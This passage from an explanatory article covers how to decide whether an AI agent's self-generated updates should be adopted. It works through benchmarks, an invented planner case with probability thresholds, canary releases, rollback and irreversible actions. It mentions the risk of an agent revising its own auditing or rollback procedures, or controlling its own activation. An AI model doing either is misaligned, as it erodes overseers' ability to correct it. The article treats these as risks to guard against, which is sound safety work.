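| Observation | Do real events turn out better, or closer to the prediction? | Conditions during the trial happened to suit the candidate | The gain is real but too small or too slow to show | Time, and harm if the candidate fails in use |
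| Invariance | Does the lead survive changes that shouldn't matter? | The same bias helps the candidate in every variation | The change removes information the candidate uses properly | Repeated runs |
| Proof checking | Does the program meet the specification on every input it covers? | The specification leaves out something important | The claim is true but nobody finds a proof | Writing the specification and the proof |
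| Measured performance | How much better does the candidate score on these tasks? | The score no longer tracks the goal | Faulty tests reject correct work, or there are too few tasks | Good tasks and computing time |

Some results are requirements, so they don't belong in a calculation of odds. If an agent must never delete a customer's files, a high benchmark score can't make up for deleting them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes accepting a candidate only if it is better by a worthwhile margin on at least one main objective, at most slightly worse on any protected ability, and within all fixed limits, such as the tools it may use.

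A study of self-modifying agents supports protecting existing abilities separately. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after a failure, and an outside gate then replayed a few earlier cases with each new rule. Of the 383 rules that the gate rejected after a replay, 211 fixed the original failure but made something else worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. However, each round replayed at most five cases, so some of these rejections may be due to chance.

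### An invented case from start to finish

This example and its numbers are invented. A coding agent rewrites its planner, the part that decides what to do in what order. The team that runs the agent wants it to complete more of the company's programming jobs, and considers a gain of 5 percentage points worthwhile. One in five earlier planner changes was a real improvement. A false acceptance would be nine times as harmful as a false rejection, so the team needs a 90% probability that the new planner is a real improvement before accepting it.

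The agent supplies a proof that the new planner is memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory outside its own area. A trusted checker accepts the proof. The team can stop worrying about that kind of fault in the planner, but a memory-safe planner can still make bad plans, so the probability stays at 20%.

On 300 benchmark tasks, the score rises from 50% to 57%, with 45 tasks gained and 24 lost. This counts as a pass on a test that, in the team's experience, 80% of improvements and 10% of other changes pass. The team can say that the new planner does better on these tasks as worded, and the probability that it is a real improvement rises to 67%.

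When the team rewords the tasks, the lead shrinks to 2 points, with 36 gains and 30 losses. The reworded tasks aren't independent of the originals, so the team looks only at earlier candidates that had passed the benchmark. Among those, the lead shrank this much for 30% of the improvements and 60% of the others. So the odds that the new version is an improvement halve, from 2 to 1 to even.

Finally, the team randomly assigns 400 real jobs, 200 to each planner. The old planner completes 60% and the new one 63%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +13 points. If improvements add 5 points and other changes add nothing, this result is only 1.1 times as likely with an improvement as with another change.

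| Evidence | What it licenses | Probability of an improvement |
|---|---|---:|
| Record of earlier changes | A starting estimate | 20% |
| Proof of memory safety | One safety requirement is met | 20% |
| Benchmark, +7 points | The candidate is probably better on these tasks as worded | 67% |
| Reworded benchmark, +2 points | Some of the lead may depend on the wording | 50% |
| Field trial, +3 points | Both a useful gain and a loss remain possible | 53% |

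The team shouldn't replace the old planner at 53%, but it also has no good evidence that the new one is worse. It should record the result as inconclusive rather than a rejection, because the two call for different next steps.

The easiest next step is to examine the tasks where rewording removed the gain. If most of the original versions name the file that needs fixing and the reworded ones don't, the new planner may be better only when a task names the file. The team can test this explanation on new tasks written both ways. If it is right, and the gain also appears on real jobs that name a file, the team can use the new planner for those jobs and keep the old one for the rest.

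If there is no such pattern, the team needs a larger field trial whose size it fixes in advance. With 1,600 new jobs for each planner, a candidate that really adds 5 points has about a 77% chance of reaching the 90% threshold, compared with about 1.5% for one that adds nothing.

The team can also calculate whether that trial is worth running. Rejecting the candidate now has an expected loss of 0.53 units, where one unit is what the company would lose by rejecting a real improvement. Running the trial and following its result reduces the expected loss to about 0.18 units. The trial is therefore worth running if it costs less than the difference, about 0.35 units. If it costs more, the team should reject the candidate.

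### Releasing in stages

The team could run the larger trial as a limited release. If the team can switch back within minutes and only a few users see the new planner, a false acceptance may do no more harm than a false rejection. The threshold for this stage is then 50%, which the candidate just meets. The threshold for replacing the old planner for everyone would still be 90%.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* describes four stages. The evaluator freezes the candidate, tests it, gives it limited real work, and makes it permanent only if that work goes well. Engineers call the third stage a *canary*. An agent that only reads documents might handle a small share of real requests. One that can change records might first run in shadow mode, where it proposes actions without carrying them out.

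The candidate must not modify itself during the canary, because the new version would not be the one that passed the tests. Before the canary starts, the evaluator has to decide which results will end it and who has the authority to end it. If people will check the results every day, they need a test that stays valid under repeated checking, such as the acceptance test in *PACE*.

The incumbent should handle similar work over the same period. When Tayebati and colleagues had no suitable old cases to replay, they checked whether the original failure came back over the next three sessions. They regard this as much weaker evidence, partly because it can't reveal damage to other abilities. A short canary can also miss rare failures, since a fault that affects one job in 1,000 will usually not appear in 100 jobs.

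Passing these tests doesn't determine who may approve the release. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats a successful test as evidence to use in the release decision, not as permission to release. For example, someone may have good reasons to refuse a planner that performs better but needs access to customers' payment details.

### Keeping a way back

Saving the old code is often not enough to restore the old version. *Exo* (2026), which describes an agent that can edit its own program while running, distinguishes between restoring the agent's code, its stored memory, and the files and programs it was working on. The record of what happened stays intact, so the agent keeps the evidence of what it tried. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback must also restore search indexes and links to other software. If the new planner has saved its notes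 in a format the old one can't read, restoring only the code will leave the old planner without its notes.

Before the release, the team should rehearse returning to the previous version with realistic data and measure how long it takes. If the only attempt took two days, an estimate of "minutes" is useless in the threshold calculation.

The candidate also shouldn't control its own activation. In *Exo*, a separate program called the guardian builds each new version and decides whether to activate it. By default, the guardian checks only whether the build succeeds, so it needs better tests before it can serve as an acceptance gate. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to revise its own auditing or rollback procedures may weaken people's ability to correct it later. Such revisions need approval from someone outside the system, even when they look like routine maintenance.

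### When there is no way back

Restoring the old planner won't retrieve an email or a payment that the new one has sent. The evaluator should list such actions before the canary begins, then block them, delay them or require a person to approve each one. Some actions can be partly undone, for instance with a refund, but people who have read a leaked document will still know what it says.

Sometimes the modification itself is permanent, as when a system deletes the data it learned from. The best response is often to make the change reversible. The evaluator can keep a copy of the data out of the system's reach for a year and see how the system does without it. If only part of a modification is permanent, the evaluator can release the rest first.

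If no such arrangement is possible, the threshold has to rise. Suppose a false acceptance would do 99 times as much harm as a false rejection. The evaluator then needs a 99% probability that the improvement is real. If the system passes three tests like those at the start of this section, and the tests are independent, the probability is 99.2%, but about half of real improvements would fail at least one test.

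At this level, even a small shared blind spot matters. Suppose 1% of non-improvements have a flaw that none of the tests can detect. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 102 improvements would pass all three tests, along with eight candidates that have the hidden flaw and perhaps one other non-improvement. The probability that a passing candidate is an improvement falls to 92%, and adding tests with the same blind spot can't remove those eight. Unless the evaluator can find a test that would detect the flaw, the incumbent should stay.
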